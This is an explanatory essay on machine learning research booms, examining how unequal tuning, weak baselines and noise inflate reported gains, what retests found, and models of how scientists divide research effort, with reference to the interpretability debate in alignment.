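# What past machine learning booms left behind, and what they say about booms in alignment research

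## What a research boom is and how its results are judged

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Research in it tends to come in booms. A research boom is a period of a few years in which a large share of a field's papers pursue variants of one method. It starts when a new method produces a good result. Hundreds of papers propose variations on the method within two or three years, and then most of the field moves on.

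Research booms happen in other sciences too. *Bandwagons I, too, have known* (2016), an article on plant breeding, defines a bandwagon as an idea, activity or cause that grows more fashionable as more people adopt it. Calling something a bandwagon therefore suggests that people joined because others had, whereas "boom" leaves open whether they joined for that reason or because the method worked.

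### Four booms

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose the structure of a neural network, including the number and kinds of layers and the connections between them. The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). It drew wide attention only after Zoph and Le, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), trained one network to generate designs for others and rewarded it based on how accurate those networks were. They hoped to automate a job that took experts a great deal of time. The boom ran from about 2017 into the early 2020s, and White and colleagues count over 1,000 papers in two years of it.

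A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained in competition. The generator produces data, usually images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). Hopes for it were high because, in theory, training networks of unlimited capacity would recover the true distribution of the data. By the end of 2016, one of the field's main conferences had held a tutorial on GANs, later written up as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). The stream of GAN papers continued until about 2021.

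A capsule network is made of capsules, small groups of neurons that each output a vector. The vector represents an object or part of one, including its pose, and its length gives the probability that the object or part is present. A routing procedure sends each capsule's output mainly to the higher-level capsules it agrees with. *Grouping Capsules Based Different Types* (2019) dates the idea to a 2011 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The boom began when *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, presented a version that trained well, and it lasted perhaps four years. Capsules were supposed to stack into trees that represent whole objects above their parts. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) describes this as a nice idea that didn't get much traction until the 2017 paper.

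Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, with a task made from the data itself. In the contrastive version, the network sees two altered copies of one image and learns to give them similar internal representations that differ from those of other images. This boom ran from about 2018, when *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* appeared, to about 2021. Researchers hoped to do without human labels, and *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) came close. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a linear classifier using representations learned by its method, SimCLR, reached 76.5% accuracy, which was no worse than a standard network trained on the labels.

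### The usual course

A research boom starts with a result, not just an idea. Neural architecture search (NAS) and capsule networks had both existed for years before many researchers worked on them. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a statistical study of the machine learning literature, remarks that methods usually become popular after beating earlier ones on some dataset by a large margin.

Variants come next. Zoph and Le had used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, which few laboratories could afford. An earlier survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), records that a wide variety of methods quickly followed that needed less computation or gave better results. Variants can differ very little. *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020) describes SimCLR as an earlier method, AMDIM, with a few minor tweaks. Small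 tweaks can still matter, since SimCLR improved on the previous best result by 7% in relative terms.

After some years, somebody retests a batch of the published methods, using the same data, tuning effort and training procedure for each. The differences between variants often shrink in this equal-conditions comparison. The method then either declines or passes into ordinary practice, where people use it without writing papers about it.

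How long a boom takes to rise and fade depends on what one measures. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 13,388 AI papers from May 2023 to April 2026 and tracked each topic's share of the monthly total. The median topic took eight months to peak and then lost half its share within a month. Part of that drop is probably noise, because the study includes topics with as few as 15 papers. A topic that small might peak at four papers in a month, and a fall to two the next month would count as a halving. The study also covers only papers that were trending on one website, about 2–3% of those on the main preprint server, so it measures attention more than the amount of research being done. In physics the decline is far slower. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) reports that topics with few applications grew fast and then decayed over decades, while useful ones such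 as lasers and transistors grew at least as fast as physics publishing as a whole.

### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems whose work people can no longer check. A 2023 forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, explains that this is difficult because current techniques rely on human supervision, and humans will not be able to reliably supervise a model that surpasses them. It also cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical researchers in the field at the time. If fifty of them worked on the wrong method, that would be a sixth of the field.

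The boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) prompted most of the worry. An SAE is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a concept a person could name. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford researcher's annotated song lyrics from 2026, claims that from May 2024 to March 2025 people treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The period ends with a Google DeepMind report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They tried using SAEs to recognise harmful requests, a practical task, and found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations. The team moved its effort elsewhere and speculated in the report that the community had somewhat over-invested in SAEs.

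Others went much further. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort to reverse-engineer models have given no insight into their behaviour. *The Field of AI Alignment* claims that most safety researchers pick problems because they are easy, not because they are plausible bottlenecks to human survival. The post mostly takes that claim as given and grants that many people will disagree. By contrast, agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection. These writers disagree partly about facts, but also about what should count as a result and what to compare it with.

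### How a method can win without being better

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed measure of success, which lets separate teams compare their results. A baseline is a simpler method that a new one must improve on. Most claims in a boom have the form "our method beats the baseline on this benchmark". Such a claim can be accurate and still mislead, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a team proposes a new layer for image classifiers, called Twist, that in fact does nothing. Training a network involves settings that the network does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. Researchers try several values and keep the best, a process called hyperparameter tuning. Suppose that across the settings a sensible person would try, the scores of the ordinary network and the Twist network both follow a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard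 deviation of one percentage point. The team tries 2 settings for the ordinary network and 50 for the Twist network.

The more draws you take from a bell curve, the higher the best one tends to be. On average, it lies about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for 2 draws and 2.25 for 50. So the team can expect to report roughly 90.6% for the baseline and 92.2% for Twist, a gain of over one and a half points from a layer that does nothing. Nobody has cheated, and anyone who copies the best of the 50 Twist settings will get the good score too. But it is a mistake to credit the layer, because the ordinary network would catch up if the team tried 50 settings on it as well.

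Chance adds a smaller error. Every training run starts from random choices set by a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different score. If one network's scores vary by half a point across ten seeds, a lead of 0.2 points from a single run of each method is very weak evidence that one method is better.

Equal tuning reveals that Twist is useless, and other tests help find what improved the score. An ablation removes one component and measures how much the score drops. If the team had introduced Twist along with a longer training schedule, it could remove Twist, keep the schedule, and see whether the score changed. A random baseline keeps the component but replaces the part thought to produce the result with random choices. For NAS, that means picking architectures at random from the same set of options. For SAEs, agarriga reports a test by Heap and colleagues (2025),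 who applied the method to language models with random, untrained weights. SAEs combined with automatic labelling of their features seemed to work about as well there as on trained models. A random baseline like this shows that the score does not measure what people thought it did, but it can't show whether the SAEs or the labelling are at fault. agarriga suspects the labelling more.

Real papers are rarely as clear-cut as Twist, but many share some of its features. Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 architectures on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. They then took the best one and ran a small search over its learning rate and three other settings. Its final error rate was 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of similar design, a difference of nine images on a test set of 10,000. They computed the test score only once, which guards against picking a lucky number,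 and the designers of the earlier network had presumably tuned theirs too. Still, the margin is so small that nobody can tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the architecture search.

### What a boom can leave behind

Winning a benchmark is only evidence of a more durable result. The clearest durable result is a method that is still in use. The test is whether people choose it over the alternatives for work other than writing papers about it.

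A boom can also leave behind a component that researchers reuse in other methods. Chen and colleagues found that adding a small network between the representation and the training objective improved SimCLR substantially, and researchers can use that network without the rest of SimCLR. Such components are easy to undercount because people soon stop mentioning where they came from.

Measuring tools and datasets may outlive the methods they were used to compare. NAS-Bench-101, which White and colleagues call the first tabular benchmark for neural architecture search, lists the performance of 423,624 architectures. Researchers with a new search algorithm can look up the scores instead of training the networks, which makes it practical to run the baselines properly.

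An explanation is an account of why something works that applies beyond a single case. The GAN literature has had one from the start. In his tutorial, Goodfellow notes that the simplest form of the contest between the two networks resembles minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. But an explanation can be correct and still cover less than practitioners need. Here, the guarantee that the contest settles down assumes that each player can adjust its whole function directly, which real networks cannot do.

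Finally, a boom can leave a well-supported negative result, which is good evidence that a method fails at a specified task after a fair trial. When the DeepMind team got disappointing scores, it suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat data, so it trained them further on chat data and tested them again. The team's post reports that the scores improved but a gap remained. This second result is more informative than the first failure. If people just stop using a method, they leave no negative result, because nobody knows whether it failed or only went out of fashion, and somebody may later spend another year on it.

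### What "wasted" means

Counting these results doesn't show whether a boom wasted effort, because that depends on what the same people would otherwise have done. Suppose a boom yields 1,000 papers, of which ten matter. If those researchers would otherwise have written 1,000 papers of which five mattered, the boom was a good use of their time. If fifty would have mattered, it was a bad one. Saying that the choice to join a boom turned out badly is also different from saying that it was a poor bet given what people knew when they made it.

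It is hard to know what would have happened without a boom, and booms themselves make it harder. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who must each commit to one of two fields, A or B, where A looks slightly more promising at the start. Their rewards follow the reputation of the field they join, and news about a field arrives faster when more people work in it. In the version where only bad news can arrive, confidence *p* that A is viable grows at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*) as long as none does, where λ rises with the number of people in A. Each new researcher therefore makes A more attractive to the next, and unless bad news comes early, everyone joins A and nobody explores B. Grants can send everyone to B instead, but they can't split researchers between the two fields. When only good news can arrive, a second, smaller surge into B sometimes follows. The model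 assumes that nobody ever switches fields, which is too strong for machine learning, where people change methods often, but its lesson about evidence holds under a weaker assumption. A crowd that stays in A without finding a flaw learns something about A but almost nothing about B, and showing that the boom was wasteful requires evidence about both.

Popularity and citation counts cannot establish whether a boom's results hold up. A citation from a paper that refutes a method counts as much as one from a paper that builds on it, and a widely used baseline collects citations from everyone who beats it. Agreement among researchers is also weaker evidence than it feels to them. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a trade-off in which scientists feel surer of their shared findings as they grow closer, but those findings become less likely to replicate because the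 people confirming them are no longer independent.

A topic's falling popularity proves just as little. Du and colleagues class large language models as a declining topic because their share of papers is shrinking, even though the number of papers about them is still growing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) shows that as work on images and language grew during the deep learning boom, the shares of symbolic methods and some other statistical methods fell. These declines identify work the boom may have crowded out, but publication counts can't show what the missing papers on symbolic methods would have found.

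## The case that booms mostly produce noise

Popularity is poor evidence either way, so critics of booms have to start from the results. They argue that most of the improvements published during a boom come from tuning, luck, or unrelated changes to the training procedure rather than from the new methods. Many papers can therefore each beat the baseline while the field makes little progress.

Some made-up numbers show how bad this could get. Suppose one variant in ten really helps. Papers report a gain for 90% of the variants that help and, because comparisons are loose, for 50% of the useless ones. Out of 100 variants, 9 good ones and 45 useless ones would then have a published gain, so only one published gain in six would be real. If stricter comparisons cut the rate for useless variants from 50% to 5%, two in three would be real. The critic can therefore grant that a boom turns up good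 variants and still object that readers can't tell which ones they are.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how comparisons get so loose. One habit they criticise is failing to identify where a gain came from. Researchers often propose several changes at once and skip the ablations, though sometimes only one of the changes matters. The paper then seems to contain more work than it does, and readers conclude that they need all of the changes. Sometimes none of them matters. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of gains credited to new architectures came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

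Peer review doesn't reliably filter such papers out, and it may encourage them. Reviewers favor technical novelty, so a new layer is easier to publish than a finding that the old one works well with a different learning rate. Reviewers also have little power to get a paper fixed. If they reject one with strong numbers and weak evidence, the authors may submit it elsewhere without fixing it, so accepting it may seem the best option. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Although three ideas bundled together look more impressive, a simple idea reported along with two failed ones should count for more if the gain is the same.

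The paper presents its account of the causes as speculation. It also relies on hand-picked examples, so it can't establish how common the problem is. Finding that out requires rerunning the methods.

### Weak baselines

Metric learning is the clearest case. It trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart, which is what image search needs. Two classic training objectives, or losses, date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart. The triplet loss only requires an image to be closer, by some margin, to a matching image than to a non-matching one. Many later papers reported scores more than double those of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher than those of the triplet loss.

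*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined the source of those figures. Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only *N*/2 pairs from each batch of *N* images. In a batch of 32, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later authors copied the scores instead of running the old losses.

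New methods had other advantages too. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network, ResNet50, while competing methods used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs and GoogleNet scores 41.1%. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training. According to a comment in the code, this raised accuracy by two points, but the paper never mentioned it. Most papers also had no separate validation data. The researchers checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best figure, which is the Twist team's mistake from the earlier example with the added problem of using the test set.

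Musgrave and colleagues then gave every loss the same network, batch size and image processing. They tuned each loss's own settings with 50 rounds of automated search, without using the test set, and trained the network ten times with the best settings they found. The table gives some of the results. The score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, using the combined output of four networks.

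| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

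On the bird photographs, a loss from 2006 has the highest score of any loss tested. On cars and products, the best newer losses beat it by three to four points. That gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so thirteen years of work did produce some improvement, though nothing like a doubling. CosFace and ArcFace, the top scorers on cars and products, came from face verification. This is awkward for the field, because metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their experiments, although nothing about them is specific to faces.

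Many of these papers also offered a theory of why the new loss worked better. As Musgrave and colleagues point out, if the gain doesn't exist, the explanation of it must be wrong too. So a boom of this kind can end without improving either performance or understanding.

Much the same thing happened with optimizers, the algorithms that decide how to change a network's weights at each training step. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and in a string of papers researchers claimed that their alternatives trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model of 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a claimed twofold speedup could be entirely due to a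 poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers by the same procedure, varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly improved the result, until no further change helped. To measure a rival's speed, they used a curve fitted to AdamW's results to estimate how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided that by the amount the rival had used. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the advantage had shrunk to about 1.1 times and no longer showed up on practical benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the strongest rivals, averaged 66.98%.

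Two of the rivals are good tests of the critic's diagnosis. The team behind Soap had tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The team behind Sophia had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate look much smaller than it normally is. Sophia's claimed doubling of speed mostly disappeared. So careful tuning of the baseline helps a great deal, but other faults can still make a comparison misleading.

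The optimizer boom still had some value. The fastest rivals all multiply the gradient by matrices instead of scaling each number separately, which is a useful pattern to know, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, trained it with a variant of Muon. Even a speed-up of 1.1 times would cut the amount of training data needed by about 9%. But researchers still disagree about which optimizer is best. In a similar comparison at around the same time, Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, since Semenov's most heavily tuned runs used at most 0.1 million tokens per step and Wen's used at least 0.4 million.

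### Lucky runs on small tests

Research on reasoning in language models has often used small tests and too few repeated runs, so luck can have a large effect on the results. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, there was a surge of papers on training smaller models to reason. Many used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A popular test was AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, on which one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

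Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much benchmark scores vary by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gives different answers under different seeds. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If you run that model twice, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points, so the scores will differ by roughly seven points or more about one time in three. Changing the hardware can also change the score. One model's score varied by up to 8% between computing clusters.

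The team retested models that others had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% for their three models. Averaged over ten seeds, those models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the starting model's 28.7%. Only one model, DeepScaleR, improved clearly across the benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on the following year's problems, on which the starting model scored 22.3%.

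The new problems matter because a team can overfit to an old test without training on it, by keeping whichever version of its model scores best. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that FastCuRL was overfitted, since it scored 36.3% on AIME'24 but made no significant gain on the newer set. This is less certain than their conclusion about Open-RS, because FastCuRL still averaged 4.7 points more than the starting model on the newer problems. With only 30 questions, it is hard to tell whether that is a small real gain or chance.

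Some large gains held up in the same retest. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions from a larger one. In the version called OpenThinker, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the newer problems. Reinforcement learning worked well on models that hadn't already learned from R1. It raised the score of one such model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 51.7% to 73.5% on a larger set of 500 problems, though the original developers' ordinary instruction tuning had reached 74.7%. The noise was concentrated in small refinements to a model that was already good. Since all of these models are small, the results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale large companies use.

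### Gains that don't transfer

A gain can survive retuning and repeated runs and still depend on the code or task where it was first found. Researchers have proposed modifications to nearly every part of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than forty of these modifications in one codebase. They trained each modified model with about 223 million parameters, or a similar amount of computation, and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

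Most of the Transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference or did harm. The ordinary Transformer finished pretraining with a loss of 1.838, where lower is better. The Evolved Transformer, a product of architecture search, finished at 1.863. The modifications that helped were mostly simple changes, such as the activation function SwiGLU, which reached 1.789, or changes that used more parameters or computation. Several of the other helpful ones came from the codebase the team was using. That is suspicious, since a generally useful modification should help in other codebases too.

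The team might have implemented other people's ideas badly, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. All six who replied said it was correct. The team also tried tuning one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two of 25 configurations beat their first attempt, and the better one still fell short of the ordinary Transformer.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), using newer modifications and models with 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications against a baseline and scored each by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The scores of three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Compared with that variation, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no detectable difference.

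If all 19 modifications were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Only two of the six apparent improvements passed the stricter threshold, and one of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds the team tried. Judging modifications by validation loss alone would also have been misleading. A modification called Sigmoid Attention ended with a loss only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

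### How far to trust the retests

The paper by Zhao and colleagues also shows how a retest can be too harsh. At 3 billion parameters, all seven of the promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The two with the largest gains had both failed the corrected test at the smaller size. If the noise at 3 billion parameters is close to the 0.2 points measured earlier, gains that large are hard to attribute to chance. However, the team trained only one baseline at that size, and an unusually weak one would make all seven modifications look better than they are. Still, a modification can fail a strict test on a single run and have a real effect, and the claim that "most modifications do not transfer" obscures this.

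Fixed settings also make some of these comparisons harsher. Musgrave's team and Wen's team tuned every method, whereas Narang's and Zhao's mostly left the settings alone. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't need special settings. That is a fair demand from someone who wants to drop a new part into an existing system, but a part that needs special settings could still be better. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step) of about 0.1, and Lion, a similar optimizer, with about 0.6, so giving both the same value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even Musgrave's team, which tuned each loss in its metric learning comparison, used the same batch size for all of them. When the team raised the batch size from 32 to 256, FastAP, which did so poorly in the table, caught up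 with the others on bird photographs.

Rebuilding a method can also change it. Zhao and colleagues used the same code base for all their models, and it could not support part of a design called HyperConnections, so they tested the design without that part. This version did badly, but that is weak evidence about the original.

The literatures that get retested also aren't a random sample. People are more likely to retest a literature they already distrust, and a paper titled a "reality check" attracts more interest if its results are disappointing. The comparisons here are good evidence that most of the gains reported in a literature can be spurious, but they can't show that this is true of most literatures.

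### Two replies to the critic

Defenders of booms can accept nearly all of these findings and still argue that a boom's value may lie in a few rare variants, while the retests describe the typical one. The Transformer studies support this rather well. SwiGLU and a simplified normalisation step called RMS norm were among the few changes that helped in Narang's 2021 tests, and by 2026 both were part of the baseline against which Zhao and colleagues tested new modifications. A comparison against the current baseline can't measure that kind of progress, because each successful change becomes part of the baseline and makes it harder to beat.

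The critic can reply that somebody still had to find those few among the forty, and the original papers didn't help, since nearly all of them reported improvements. It is also unclear how much of a boom the discovery required. Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU in 2020, was one of Narang's coauthors and had worked on the Transformer from the start. A small group of experienced people might have found SwiGLU without the other papers. But RMS norm came from a different pair of researchers, so the useful changes didn't all come from one well-placed group.

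A related defence of booms is that they make retests possible. Musgrave and colleagues could compare thirteen losses because other people had invented them and agreed on common datasets. Without so many researchers in the field, there would have been little to check and little reason to check it. This is true, but it justifies only as much of the boom as the retest needed. How soon a retest comes also matters. The retest of reasoning models appeared about three months after R1, when researchers could still change course, whereas metric learning went through four years of inflated claims before Musgrave's team published.

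Lipton and Steinhardt also consider the objection to their own argument that a faster, noisier process may make more progress overall. Their example is the paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose ImageNet results won over much of the field to deep learning. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that most papers could meet a higher standard with a few extra days of experiments. The example also works better for the paper that starts a boom than for those that follow. No plausible amount of tuning or luck could have produced Krizhevsky's result, but only careful comparison can distinguish a follow-up that claims a gain of one or two points from Twist.

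## The case that booms are a sensible way to search

A search can be worthwhile even if nearly every attempt fails. On this view, a boom makes sense if it helps researchers find the few good ideas more reliably than they would in a calmer field.

Suppose a boom consists of 200 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of producing something of lasting value. The chance that they all fail is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The boom would probably be worthwhile even though about 99 in every 100 papers would be duds, and someone who read them at random might reasonably call the literature noise.

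Now suppose the projects fall into 20 groups of ten, and those in each group are so alike that they succeed or fail together. That makes only 20 independent tries, so the chance of at least one success drops to 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. The average is still two successful papers per boom, but most booms produce none, and roughly one in five or six produces ten versions of the same good idea.

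Near-copies have some use, because a sound idea can fail through a bug or a bad learning rate. If each team has a 50% chance of getting a sound idea to work, having three teams try it instead of one raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 87.5%. Seven more teams add only about twelve percentage points.

So the defence depends on how different the attempts are. In *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models of scientific teamwork, Ryan Muldoon argues that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences between the researchers. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) found in simulations that such differences help only when the problem is hard enough. We can learn little about either condition by counting papers. The 1,000 papers on neural architecture search that White and colleagues counted were surely not 1,000 independent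 attempts, but we can't tell from the total how many were.

### Why chasing credit can help

If variety matters so much, a field needs something that spreads its researchers across different approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that ambition can do this better than a pure love of truth.

He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or they can guess and build toy models, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use crystallography, and they never find the structure if only model building would have worked.

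In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Take 100 chemists, with *p* = 0.5 for crystallography, *p* = 0.3 for model building and *k* = 0.05 for both. If all 100 choose crystallography, their chance of success is about 50%. Kitcher's formula for the best number of crystallographers is

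*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the total number of chemists. It gives 55 crystallographers and 45 model builders, whose combined chance of success is about 74%. Beyond that point, another crystallographer adds less than another model builder would.

Suppose instead that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance at the prize. Each person's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Crowding makes crystallography less attractive, so people leave it until no one would gain by switching. With these numbers they settle at 66 and 34, and the community's chance of success is about 73%. That is almost as good as the best possible split and far better than what the selfless chemists achieved.

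This weakens a common complaint about booms, because even if researchers joined one to help their careers, that doesn't mean too many did. But the model justifies only an uneven split between methods, not a boom that absorbs nearly everyone.

### When a method needs a critical mass

Kitcher also considers methods for which the first few workers achieve little. Suppose a method needs *m* people to reach its full potential, and its chance of success with a smaller number *n* is *p*(3*n*<sup>2</sup> − 2*n*<sup>3</sup>/*m*)/*m*<sup>2</sup>. As *n* grows, this chance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With *m* = 40 and the same values of *p*, 100 chemists could split 60 to 40 and have an 80% chance of success.

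They may never get there. If all 100 start in crystallography, each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switched to model building alone would have a chance of about 0.06%, so nobody moves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move everyone together. If twelve people switch at once, each has a slightly better chance than before, about 0.54%, and others can then improve their chances by following. The DeepMind team made this kind of group move when it shifted its effort away from sparse autoencoders. A doctoral student working alone would find such a move harder.

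With the same curve, a small field does better to concentrate. If there are only 40 chemists, putting all of them on crystallography gives a 50% chance of success, while splitting them evenly gives 40%, because neither group is large enough to get much done. This is a better argument for booms than the prize, since it justifies real concentration. It seems plausible for a new machine learning method, which may need shared code, datasets and much practical know-how before anyone can tell whether it works. But it would not justify adding a 200th person when 40 are enough.

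The models rely on strong assumptions. The prize seekers know how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. For simplicity, he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Muldoon and a co-author have criticised his model and a related one by Michael Strevens. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of that project, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how the models behave.

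For machine learning, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone can recognise a correct answer. In Kitcher's story, nobody wins the prize with a wrong structure, but researchers can publish a useless layer like Twist if they tune it more than the baseline.

### Credit for being first

Credit for a scientific discovery usually goes to whoever makes it first, and others working on the same problem get little or none, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens defends this rule as a way of allocating researchers between programmes, and argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. For example, a second proof of a theorem is worth much less than the first, so society gains little by paying people to keep looking for one.

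Some of machine learning fits this description. Once one method produces good image representations, a second that does equally well is not much use. But a paper that beats the baseline by a fraction of a point still earns credit as a new result, so someone who joins a boom in its third year can publish. If people can keep claiming firsts for small variations, the priority rule does little to discourage latecomers.

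Strevens later examined how his mechanism could fail. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) defines herding as one research programme having far more people than the optimum, and considers several possible causes. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) studies one cause, a reluctance to take research risks. Herding was surprisingly robust in Weisberg's models, and paying people to take risks had a small but significant effect on a community's progress. A grant programme for unusual ideas may therefore help without ending a boom.

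A more serious difficulty comes from *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), which argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence assumes findings replicate, and that the priority rule systematically discourages anyone from checking. This is the same incentive that should spread researchers across methods. Defenders of booms therefore can't assume that somebody else will identify spurious gains, because the people who might do so are working under the same incentives.

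### Keeping a rival method alive

Even a well-divided field has to decide when to give up on the weaker method. In a 2010 simulation, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a group of imaginary scientists two methods, one that succeeded 50% of the time and one that succeeded 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist made 1,000 attempts with whichever method had seemed better so far, then looked at the results of the colleagues they were connected to. With rates this close, the worse method comes out ahead in nearly half of single-round comparisons.

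Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. When results spread widely, an unlucky early run could lead the whole group to abandon the better method. Nobody then used that method, so the group never produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped for about twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it with work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Other scholars dispute whether this case shows harm from sharing results widely.

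The benefit of sharing less also depends on the conditions. Zollman claimed it only for some circumstances, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) examines that claim. His simulated scientists chose between two methods that differed by a tenth of a percentage point, which is an unusually hard case. When he gave them very stubborn initial beliefs, full sharing worked best instead. Stubborn scientists who also saw few results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

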